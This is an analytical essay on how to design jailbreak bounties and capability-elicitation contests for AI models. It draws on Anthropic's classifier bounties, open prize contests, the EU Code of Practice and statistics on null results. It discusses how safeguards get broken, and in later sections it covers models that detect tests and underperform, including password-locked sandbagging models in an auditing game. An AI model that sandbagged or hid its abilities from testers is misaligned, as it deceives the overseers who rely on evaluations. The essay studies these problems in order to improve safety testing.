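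Participants in the demonstration also had better feedback. They could have an answer graded and adjust their attack at once, which Anthropic acknowledges made it easier to find a jailbreak. Most invited entrants learned only which of their answers had passed, and then had one more try. The questions differed too, and some were much harder than others. In the invited programme, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest.

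Even if the systems had been identical, one success would be weak evidence of which pool was better, because the different results could easily be luck. If everyone in both contests had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the 183 active entrants in the invited programme would have found none 58% of the time. If the chance instead depended on hours worked, at a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would have found none 28% of the time.

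An organiser could easily design a proper test, giving an invited group and an open group the same system, questions and feedback, and recording how many people in each were active and for how long. Because successes are so rare, the organiser would need to run the comparison on several systems, or count questions answered as well as universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's two contests show only that entrants in an open contest can find a universal jailbreak within a week.

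### The record up to 2026

Anthropic's bounties have since produced universal jailbreaks too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on campaigns against four systems, each with eight questions, and calls a jailbreak high-risk if it gets more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The last column of the table gives the number of jailbreaks that got all eight.

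| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that got all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

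Anthropic's bounty was invitation-only in 2025, so selected entrants can evidently find universal jailbreaks if they make enough attempts. The four they found against the earlier design are especially strong evidence of this, because that design has the same basic structure as the prototype that the original 183 entrants failed to break. But the systems weren't identical, since Anthropic had trained new classifiers and used them to guard a newer model.

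Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems by high-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries, because some systems received far more attacks than others. The final system has the lowest rate, but it also received the fewest queries. If entrants had broken it as often per query as they broke the earlier design, they would have found about one universal jailbreak on average, and none about a third of the time. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final system as its most robust yet, and the high-risk rate is evidence for that. But 198,000 queries, which took the entrants an estimated 1,736 hours, are too few to be confident that universal jailbreaks had become rarer.

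The third system shows that a bounty can draw many queries and still miss universal jailbreaks. At the earlier design's rate, its attackers would have found about three in 569,000 queries, but they found none. That estimate is rough because Anthropic had changed half of the questions and some of the rewards for this campaign. Experts outside the bounty did find some universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty does not seem to have failed for lack of attempts. The outside experts had skills, tools or patience that the pool lacked, and more entrants like those in the pool might not have made up for that.

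Some people in a pool may not be competing. Cunningham and colleagues excluded queries from anyone whose requests the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less, because these people might have been using their free access for something else. Anthropic later replaced entrants' credits with access to one specific model, partly to prevent this. A published number of invitations, or even of accounts, can therefore be higher than the number of people competing.

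Anthropic also tried to get more from the entrants it had. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid extra for more detailed answers. It also gave entrants practice questions with the marking schemes, which improved their submissions. These changes are cheaper than recruiting hundreds of people and require no additional vetting. They might also mean fewer entrants drop out early, though Cunningham and colleagues give no figures for that.

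When a model's safeguards are weak, the number of entrants hardly matters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that its testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood testing under the same conditions. For models like the last two, an organiser needs many entrants or very skilled ones.

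For those models, the hours each person puts in may matter as much as the number of people. The person who found the one universal jailbreak against Anthropic's second system estimated that it took 100 hours, whereas active entrants in the original invited programme averaged about 26. If a method takes one person 100 hours of continuous work to develop, a thousand people who each give up after ten hours may never find it.

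## What outsiders contribute and how they can be let in

More people and more hours do not help if nobody in the pool would think of trying the method that works. A pool can have this kind of shared blind spot when the organiser selects everyone in the same way. For example, ten virologists from similar laboratories may all get stuck at the same point, and so may ten jailbreakers who learned from the same forum.

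The pool-size calculation assumed that each entrant has an independent chance of success, which isn't true if they share a blind spot. If there is a 30% chance that the missed method lies in that blind spot, adding more people of the same kind cannot raise the chance of finding it above 70%, but adding one person of a different kind might.

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) describes how the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 in 1714 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, found the practical solution by building a better clock. If Newton had chosen the entrants, they would probably all have been astronomers.

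### Scientific problems posted to strangers

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems that 26 firms posted through InnoCentive, which offers cash prizes for solutions on its clients' behalf. The firms' own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them, in some cases for years. InnoCentive did not screen anyone, and up to 80,000 scientists registered. The firms judged entries without knowing who had sent them, and accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, or 29.5%.

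The study covers over 12,000 scientists who opened at least one full problem statement. Solutions came from 993 people, and 320 of them, including 39 winners, completed a survey. They rated the problem's distance from their own field on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it), with 4 at its boundary. Each additional point raised the odds of winning by about 3.3%, after Jeppesen and Lakhani controlled for hours worked, familiarity with the problem and the decision to submit a solution.

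If the 3.3% gain per point held along the whole scale, someone at 7 would have about 21% better odds than someone at 1. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier analysis of the same problems, puts the gain for people completely outside their field at 10%. Neither effect is large, and the evidence is thin. The 3.3% figure is significant only at the 10% level, and the underlying result weakened to p = 0.11 when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. The average respondent also gave a distance of 2.9, which is inside the boundary of their own field. It is safer to conclude that, among people who chose to enter, distance from the field did not hurt, which is still a problem for an organiser who screens applicants by field.

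The distant entrants in the data chose to enter, so they are mostly people who saw a connection to the problem. A physicist with no idea how to solve a toxicology problem would not have sent anything in. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect success to fall again among people too far from the problem, so an organiser who invited 20 physicists at random would not get the same benefit. In an open call, people with a relevant idea identify themselves, whereas an organiser writing an invitation list has to guess who they are.

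Almost three quarters of the winners had built at least partly on a solution that they or someone else had already developed. One firm could not interpret a toxicology result, even after consulting specialists, until a protein crystallographer explained it with methods common in crystallography. In another case, four people won prizes for different solutions to the same problem: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist. Elicitation seems well suited to this kind of borrowing, because people in many fields now build elaborate tools around AI models and few of them work on biology.

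Outsiders also had an advantage in this study that they would not have everywhere, because the firms mostly posted problems that their own staff had failed to solve with the field's standard methods. The same applies to a contest held after a developer's own tests. The staff have already tried the obvious prompts and scaffolds, so someone who would try them again adds little.

Lakhani and colleagues also come close to separating the effect of variety from that of number. An increase of one standard deviation in the range of scientific interests among a problem's entrants raised the probability that it would be solved by 39%. Solved problems drew more submissions than unsolved ones (16.8 on average, against 7.0), but the number of submissions made no significant difference once variety was accounted for. More people usually bring more interests, however, and 166 problems are too few to separate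 the two effects with confidence. Entrants with fewer interests each also did better, so the best pool in these data was a group of specialists from different fields.

People can also be outsiders in their own field. Jeppesen and Lakhani used gender as a proxy for exclusion from the scientific establishment, and found that 7 of the 32 women in the survey had won (22%), compared with 32 of the 288 men (11%). Seven winners is a small number, and women were less likely to submit a solution, so those who did may have been unusually sure of it. But the result is another reason to doubt affiliation and reputation as entry criteria.

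### The Hong–Page theorem

People who argue for varied groups often cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, usually summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Jeppesen and Lakhani also draw on Hong and Page's work. However, the theorem cannot justify opening up a closed contest.

It concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value *V* between 0 and 1, of which exactly one has the value 1. A solver is a rule that takes any solution and returns one that is at least as good. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sets out the assumptions, of which these are the main ones:

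- All solvers value solutions in the same way, and no two solutions have the same value.
- Applying the same solver twice achieves no more than applying it once.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- From every solution except the best, at least one solver can make an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- A group works as a relay, in which each solver improves on the last one's result until nobody can go further.
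- There are unlimited copies of every solver.

Under these assumptions, there is almost surely a pool size *N* and a smaller group size *N*₁ for which *N*₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the *N*₁ individually best solvers in the pool.

The result depends on the pool containing copies of the same solver. If the pool is large enough, the "best *N*₁ solvers" are all copies of the single best one, so as a group they get stuck exactly where one of them would. The random group is large enough to contain every type of solver it needs, very likely including the best one. Romaniega argues that the assumptions about ability and diversity already contain the conclusion, and that the probability theory only makes the result look deeper.

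A small example of Romaniega's makes the mechanism clear. Four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Solver 1 can turn *a* into *b* and *c* into *d*. Solver 2 can only turn *b* into *c*, and solver 3 can only turn *a* into *b*. Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 alone reaches 0.75, and each of the others reaches 0.69. Pairs of solvers, working as a relay, do as follows:

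| Pair | Average value reached |
|---|---|
| Two copies of solver 1 | 0.75 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | 0.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | 0.81 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | 1.00 |

Solver 2 is a perfect partner for solver 1, because it can move the group on from *b*, where solver 1 is stuck. Solver 3 is as good as solver 2 on its own, but it adds nothing to solver 1, which can already do everything it can. (Romaniega writes that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform it here. That seems to be a slip, since solvers 2 and 3 together have the higher average.)

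In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson had earlier called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". Thompson pointed out that they had left out the assumption that no two solutions have the same value, without which their theorem is false. Romaniega adds that the random group is no longer guaranteed to win if the organiser of the comparison cannot pick the same solver twice, and proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic. Romaniega still thinks that diversity matters, and objects only to the claim that Hong and Page's theorem proves it.

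The theorem fits a closed contest particularly badly. The ten best applicants already differ somewhat in their habits. Entrants competing for a prize under a nondisclosure agreement also don't pass half-finished attacks to one another, so one of them has to complete an attack alone. An organiser who wanted entrants to build on one another's attacks would have to let them share their work and split the prize.

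Even without the theorem, a new entrant helps only by doing something the others cannot. Whether experts chosen in the same way tend to get stuck in the same places is an empirical question, and simulations offer some evidence. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Hong and Page also simulated teams searching for the highest of many points on a circle, and varied teams of middling solvers could beat more uniform teams of top performers. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that the best individual strategies for a problem tend to be similar, so a group of top performers explores less ground. Random groups' advantage in variety depends on the problem having many dead ends and many possible ways to search.

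Getting the most out of an AI model plausibly meets both conditions. But *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which ability tended to matter more than diversity on difficult technical problems, and planning work with a pathogen is one of those. Organisers should probably set a minimum level of ability and then choose for diversity among the people who reach it.

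### What insiders and outsiders find in web browsers

Software allows a more direct comparison between a company's own testers and outsiders. For *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues collected 25,358 security reports on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. External bug hunters submitted about 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

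The two groups found different kinds of flaws. In Chromium, the most common flaw in internal reports was a program reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it, while in external reports it was a program using a pointer to memory it had already released. For both browsers, internal and external reports also differed significantly in severity, the parts of the browser they concerned and the programming languages involved. Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties complement the expertise of internal teams.

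That conclusion is reasonable, but the data do not show that the internal teams could not have found what the external hunters found. With thousands of reports, a statistical test will detect quite small differences. Some of the differences may also come from which versions people chose to test. About 79% of external Chromium reports concerned stable releases, the versions ordinary people use, compared with 50% of internal ones. Company staff have an obvious reason to test versions still in development, and could presumably have spent more time on the stable ones if nobody else had. Gaps caused by the staff's priorities are easier to fix than gaps caused by their training.

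Atefi and colleagues also found that the flaws attackers had actually exploited differed from those that external hunters reported. In Firefox, the component that attackers exploited most often was relatively rare in external reports. They could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, so they warn that the comparison may not generalise. Contests over hazardous capabilities may have the same problem. Elicitation is adequate only relative to a stated threat group, and outsiders can make a pool of entrants more varied without making it more like the people the developer is worried about. If the threat is a small team with a modest budget and months to spend, the organiser could offer a prize for the best result achieved under those conditions.

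### Palisade's open hacking tracks

The closest thing to an open capability contest was in hacking, where the tasks can be harmless. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, opened AI tracks at two competitions, in which teams could enter AI agents against human teams. AI teams reached roughly the top 5% of about 400 teams in AI vs. Humans and the top 10% of about 8,000 in Cyber Apocalypse. The prize money totaled $7,500.

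Palisade supports doing this because, it says, safety organisations usually do elicitation in-house, and some earlier evaluations had badly underestimated models' hacking ability. It proposes "elicitation bounties", prizes for getting the most out of a model, as a cheap and quick complement to in-house work. It also used the human teams' results to estimate that AI agents could reliably solve challenges that took a typical human participant up to an hour.

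The best AI team at AI vs. Humans entered CAI, a hacking agent. *CAI* (2025) describes its three hours of activity there, which earned a prize of $750, and Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, give its results at both events:

| Contest | Flags captured | Rank after three hours | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 6th | 21st |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 30 of 77 | 22nd | 859th |

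The final ranks understate the agent's speed, because it stopped after three hours while other teams continued. Percentages also depend on who counts as a competitor. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count 163 teams at AI vs. Humans rather than 400, which would put 21st place in the top 13% rather than the top 5%.

These results are good evidence that an open call can attract strong elicitation for little money. They are weaker evidence that outsiders elicit capabilities better than a developer would, because the ranks compare agents with human teams, not with a developer's own attempt. To measure the elicitation gap, a contest would need the developer to attempt the challenges with the same model and submit its score before anyone else began.

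The tasks also have to be hard enough. When the leading agent captures 19 of 20 flags, a better method can capture only one more. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered CAI in other events in 2025, won several of them and now call contests of this type a solved game for well-engineered agents. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. An organiser copying Palisade today would need much harder challenges.

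The full cost was also higher than $7,500, because the teams paid for their own time. Some of them presumably had reasons other than money to enter. CAI's developers, for example, could publish their results and show off their tool. A closed contest with a broad nondisclosure agreement could not offer that, so it would probably have to pay a good deal more for the same effort.

### Open rounds on harmless tasks

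An organiser can hold an open round on harmless stand-in tasks and vet only the people who do best. Besides testing skill, an open round lets people with unusual ideas put themselves forward, as they did at InnoCentive. It also yields methods from people who will never enter the closed contest because they refuse to show a passport, won't sign the agreement or live in an excluded country. The organiser can ask every entrant to submit their method and score, then have its own staff try the promising methods on the hazardous tasks.

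Choosing finalists by total score could recreate the shared blind spot. In Romaniega's example, solvers 2 and 3 have identical averages, so a ranking would not show that only one of them is worth adding to solver 1. Looking at which tasks each entrant solved would work better. The organiser could admit the highest scorer first, then fill each remaining place with the entrant who solved the most tasks that everyone already admitted had failed. This requires no judgement about anyone's background, but the tasks must be varied enough for people to succeed on different ones.

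Vetting 20 finalists is also more manageable than vetting 1,000 applicants. The organiser can interview them, check references, and investigate warning signs instead of rejecting people because of them. Vetting fewer people does not make it easier to detect intent, and a skilled, malicious entrant could still get through. But an open round on harmless tasks teaches that person little they could not have learned by practising at home, so it adds little danger before the vetting begins.

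As with any qualifying task, performance on the stand-in may not carry over to the real subject, and the best method for a pathogen may look ordinary in the open round. The organiser could measure this problem by giving a few cleared people both sets of tasks and checking whether their scores are correlated. If they aren't, the open round is selecting finalists more or less at random.

### Methods that cleared staff run

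An organiser can also acquire an outsider's method without admitting the outsider to the contest. AISI ran a bounty like this in late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It wanted to buy or license agent scaffolds that improved performance on planning, execution and coding tasks, so that it would not underestimate the models it tested. Individuals and organisations first submitted a proposal, and AISI extended the deadline because interest was higher than expected. Those who passed would then build the scaffold to work with Inspect, AISI's software for running tests, and receive feedback along the way. The bounty also paid for new tests of dangerous capabilities, at an expected £3,000 to £15,000 for each successful task.

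AISI was collecting tools for its own testing, but the arrangement would transfer quite easily to a contest over hazardous biology. An outsider develops a scaffold, a set of prompts or a fine-tuning recipe on harmless examples and submits it in a standard format. Cleared staff check the code and run it on the hazardous tasks, using an isolated machine in case the code is malicious. The outsider never sees the questions, the answers or the model without its safeguards, so most of the reasons for checking their identity and intent disappear. The organiser must still make any checks the law requires before paying them. A nondisclosure agreement would also have much less to cover.

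The score is the only sensitive information left. If the organiser tells an outsider that their scaffold doubled the model's performance on weapons questions, the outsider learns that the scaffold is dangerous and could run it on another model at home. The organiser might report only whether a submission beat the developer's own result, or wait until it has vetted the person before telling them anything more. Paying a prize without revealing that a scaffold worked would be difficult, though the organiser could avoid this by awarding the prize for the best result on the harmless tasks.

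This safer arrangement would give outsiders less feedback. Someone who submits a scaffold and hears nothing for a week has little to guide the next attempt. The arrangement suits people who build tools much better than people who are good at noticing, halfway through a conversation, that the model has gone wrong. The person in Tang and colleagues' hacking study who saw that an agent was wasting its budget could not have put that insight into a file beforehand.

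A cleared staff member can restore some of what is lost by watching the run, describing the failure to the outsider in harmless terms ("it gives up after the third tool call") and trying whatever the outsider suggests. This is slow, and the description may leave out the detail that mattered, but it should be worth doing for the few submissions that look really different from the developer's own methods. Staff should record any changes they make, because if a scaffold works only after a week of expert repair, the result reflects their skill as much as the outsider's.

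### Tiers and the UK's hybrid

*From bugs to bypasses*, which AISI produced with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests a hybrid of open participation and extra access for trusted testers. According to Professional Security, the two bodies' advice draws partly on AISI's experience of judging an open red-teaming challenge run by Gray Swan. They did not present the hybrid as settled, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists how public such programmes should be among the questions they left for further research. They also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and wanted developers to deal with known weaknesses before opening a programme.

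A hybrid with an open tier and a trusted tier is fairly easy to design for a jailbreak bounty, because the public can already attack the product. The open tier could use questions that the safeguards block but whose answers are harmless, with automatic marking to limit the workload. Trusted testers would get the real questions, detailed feedback and free use of the model. A capability contest needs a wider gap between the tiers. The open tier would use the ordinary model and stand-in tasks, and only the trusted tier would get a model without safeguards.

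InnoCentive used a simple form of tiering. Solvers first saw an abstract of the problem, and had to accept terms that included confidentiality before they could read the rest. On average, 241 people opened the full details of each problem and ten submitted a solution, so about 24 people saw the confidential material for every one who submitted. That may be tolerable for a firm's trade secrets, but it would expose hazardous questions to too many people. An organiser should ask for a plan or a working method before the hazardous tier, so that people who are only curious drop out without seeing it.

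Whether outsiders benefit depends on how testers move from the open tier to the upper one. If promotion requires years of paid reports or a well-known employer, the upper tier will contain the same people as an invitation-only contest, and everyone else will stay in the open tier. If organizers instead promote testers for one excellent and unusual result, after checking their identity, a newcomer could reach the hazardous tasks within a single contest.

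A contest can also lose variety after participants are admitted. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly hackathons in which teams used advanced models to look for vulnerabilities in public code repositories across government. The organisers gave the teams access to the models, let them build their own tools instead of imposing a single approach, and developed the best approaches from one week to the next. This is a simple way to get different methods from a closed pool, and it resembles the relay in Hong and Page's model more than a prize contest does. It could also lead everyone to copy the first week's winner. An organiser who wants to find methods the developer missed should probably keep the teams apart until each has taken its own idea as far as it can, and then let them combine their work.

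Some outsiders will find something worth reporting without entering any tier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to set up a public channel for reporting jailbreaks and to publish the rubric it uses to grade them. Such a channel cannot replace a capability contest, because outsiders don't have the unguarded model to test. But it would cost little to collect jailbreaks this way, and the channel would reach people who had never heard of the contest or whom the organiser had turned down.

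## What it shows when a vetted pool finds nothing new

An organiser may choose its pool carefully, include outsiders and still get a null result, meaning that no participant does materially better than the developer's own tests. A null result is evidence that the developer's elicitation was good enough, but the strength of that evidence depends on who took part, what they were able to try and how likely they were to succeed if there was something to find.

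### What counts as adequate elicitation

Elicitation is adequate if nobody in the stated threat group would be expected to do materially better. European rules contain a similar idea. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission says they can meet these duties by following the safety chapter of a voluntary code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that more than two dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the code by December 2025.

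The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. The techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by performing badly on purpose. At a minimum, developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also test the model with tools and scaffolds like those in the products that will use it.

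The Code's requirement mostly concerns the effort a developer makes, but adequacy depends on the result, which a contest checks. A developer could use every technique available to a terrorist group and still combine them less well than the group would.

The term "relevant misuse actors" is vague without a description of those actors. AISI distinguishes them by elicitation skill, domain expertise and computing power. The Code is more specific about a different threat, outsiders who might break into a developer's systems. It describes them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A developer could describe the people it fears will misuse its model in similar detail.

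Such a description would show how well a contest matches the threat. A threat group of ten people working full time for three months would put in about 4,800 hours, or 480 each. The active entrants in Anthropic's first invited programme spent a similar total, an estimated 4,720 hours, but averaged only 26 each. Many short failed attempts are weak evidence about what one long attempt would achieve.

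The description should also include the number of such groups. If each group has a 10% chance of finding a method the developer missed, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 groups working independently will find it. The description should be dated too, because people will invent better methods after the contest ends.

The Code also requires developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. A developer is exempt if its model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable. It is also excused if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Evaluators must:

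- have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer
- have significant domain expertise and experience of testing models
- keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

In return, the developer must give them enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. The developer must also give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

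A jailbreak bounty on the ordinary product would probably fall short of these terms, but a capability contest could meet them. Its evaluators would then have passed much the same screening as entrants to existing closed contests, and might miss the same things. The Code does leave some room for people with unusual backgrounds. A testing team should combine technical and domain knowledge as a whole, and equivalent experience can take the place of a PhD or publications. Security would be more complicated because developers may not store or analyse outside evaluators' prompts and results without the evaluators' express permission. An organiser that wanted to log every prompt would need entrants to agree.

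### Why one success counts for more than many failures

If one entrant scores well above the developer on the same model and questions, there was a gap in the developer's elicitation. It doesn't matter how the organiser chose that entrant or how many others failed. The organiser should repeat the attempt and have someone else mark it, in case the score came from luck or a marking error.

A null result cannot settle the question in the same way, because a pool can miss a gap that exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls red-teaming effective at finding vulnerabilities but says red teams sometimes miss them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. It adds that flaws often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources.

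How far a result should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if there is a gap divided by its probability if there isn't. Multiplying the odds of a gap by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance of finding the gap if it exists. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If a false success would survive repetition and a second marking only 1% of the time, a confirmed success multiplies the odds by 65, which raises a 50% probability of a gap to over 98%. If all ten teams fail, the ratio is 0.35, which lowers the same 50% to 26%.

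The asymmetry does not hold for every kind of test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a tester learns from a fixed set of prompts about how *often* a model gives harmful answers. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher rate. A clean result is strong evidence here because harmful answers would have been common, but it is much weaker when they are rare. With rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result shifts the odds by less than 3%.

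A contest usually tests whether a better method exists. Someone who has such a method can use it repeatedly, however rarely others discover it, so a single success settles the question. If nobody succeeds, that is evidence against such a method only to the extent that the pool was likely to find one if it existed.

### The calculation

Let *g* be the probability that a gap exists before the contest, *d* each team's chance of finding it and *n* the number of teams. If the teams are independent, they all miss an existing gap with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Now suppose there is also a chance *b* that the missing method lies in a shared blind spot. The probability that they all miss it becomes

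*L* = *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ,

and the probability of a gap after a null result is

*gL* / (*gL* + 1 − *g*).

The table starts from a 50% probability that a gap exists and assumes each team has a 10% chance of finding it, unless the gap is in the blind spot.

| Teams that found nothing | Probability of a gap, no blind spot | Probability of a gap, 30% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
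| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 28% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 23% |
| No limit | approaches 0% | approaches 23% |

Sixty null results would nearly rule out a gap if the teams didn't share a blind spot. Because they do, going from 20 teams to 60 lowers the probability of a gap only from 28% to 23%, and adding more similar teams can't lower it further. Including teams from a different background can. If ten of the 20 teams don't have the blind spot, and each of them has a 10% chance of finding the method wherever it lies, the probability of a gap after 20 null results is 16% instead of 28%.

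These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the starting point. With a 30% blind spot, someone who starts at 80% can never get below 55%, while someone who starts at 20% can get as low as 7%. Given the same perfect null result, they could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about releasing the model.

The number of teams needed depends on the standard for release, which Kaur derives by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of an unnecessary delay. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful, a developer should release the model only when the odds of a problem are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from a 50% chance of a problem, that would take 44 independent teams in this example. With a 30% chance of a blind spot, no number of teams would be enough. That chance would have to be under 1%.

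The number of trials, *n*, is easy to overcount. In Kaur's account, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person, with nothing carried over from the first. By this rule, the 198,000 queries in Anthropic's last published campaign count as at most one trial per entrant, and fewer if some entrants shared ideas. Nondisclosure agreements may help, because entrants who can't talk to one another stay more independent, but they may still have learned from the same forum beforehand.

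The model can also cause a blind spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently on them. If a model underperforms whenever it detects a test, every team faces the same obstacle, whatever its background. Kaur points out that adding more sources of evidence cannot overcome a single policy like this. Varied teams would help only if some of them could make the test look like real use, or train the model to stop underperforming.

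### How instructions limit what a pool can find

A contest also gives all its entrants the same instructions, which can lead them all to take similar approaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists instructions among the factors that can significantly change what a red team finds, along with the team's composition, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes a trade-off between giving testers specific instructions and leaving the task open.

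Feffer and colleagues used AI attackers to measure the effect of instructions. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. An AI model used each version to write 100 attacks and refine them against each of five targets, which were other models or copies of itself. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

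| Property of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples of harm | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

More detailed instructions sometimes made attacks less successful. On the most heavily guarded of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm", and 5.3% when they named the manufacture of ricin, a poison. Feffer and colleagues think the specific wording triggered the model's refusals. The fixed questions in a biology bounty are also specific, though entrants can disguise them in ways that this attacker may not have tried.

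The type of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the choice of target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms participants were not told to look for. The second point holds regardless of their simulation, because a contest with ten questions about known pathogens can end in a null result while the model has a dangerous ability that none of the questions concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 companies it rated scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

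The exact percentages are less reliable. The attackers were AI models, and people may be less sensitive to wording. Only the type of harm and the level of detail were varied deliberately. The examples and definitions came with the original five sets, so their apparent effects could come from something else about those sets. A repeat with a stronger attacker gave the same patterns.

Attacks succeeded about two thirds as often without examples. If wording affects people to a similar degree, poorly worded instructions would make a null result weaker evidence that there is no gap. In the earlier calculation with no blind spot, cutting each team's chance from 10% to 6.6% would raise the probability of a gap after ten failures from 26% to 34%. An organiser could give different teams different instructions so that one badly chosen paragraph cannot mislead the whole pool.

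### Hiding something for the pool to find

Every figure in the calculation depends on each team's chance of success, which organisers usually have to guess. They could measure it by giving the pool a model with a hidden ability they already know about and seeing who finds it. Kaur calls such a model a positive control and argues that a null result cannot be weighed without one. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their testing methods succeed on them.

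The closest published example is a game that researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic played for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two were "sandbagging", which means hiding what they could do. They performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which proved that they still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

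A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. In 160 person-hours without training the models, they classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still got only two of the five right.

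Their results were better on elicitation than on detection. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. A contest entrant only needs to elicit the performance, not determine whether the model was sandbagging. If an organiser lets entrants prompt the model but not train it, the whole pool may miss an ability that training on one worked example would reveal. In hazardous biology, someone has to write that correct example, which is another reason to have a domain expert on the team.

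Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models (including five from a practice game) are too few to estimate a detection rate. They also suspect that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

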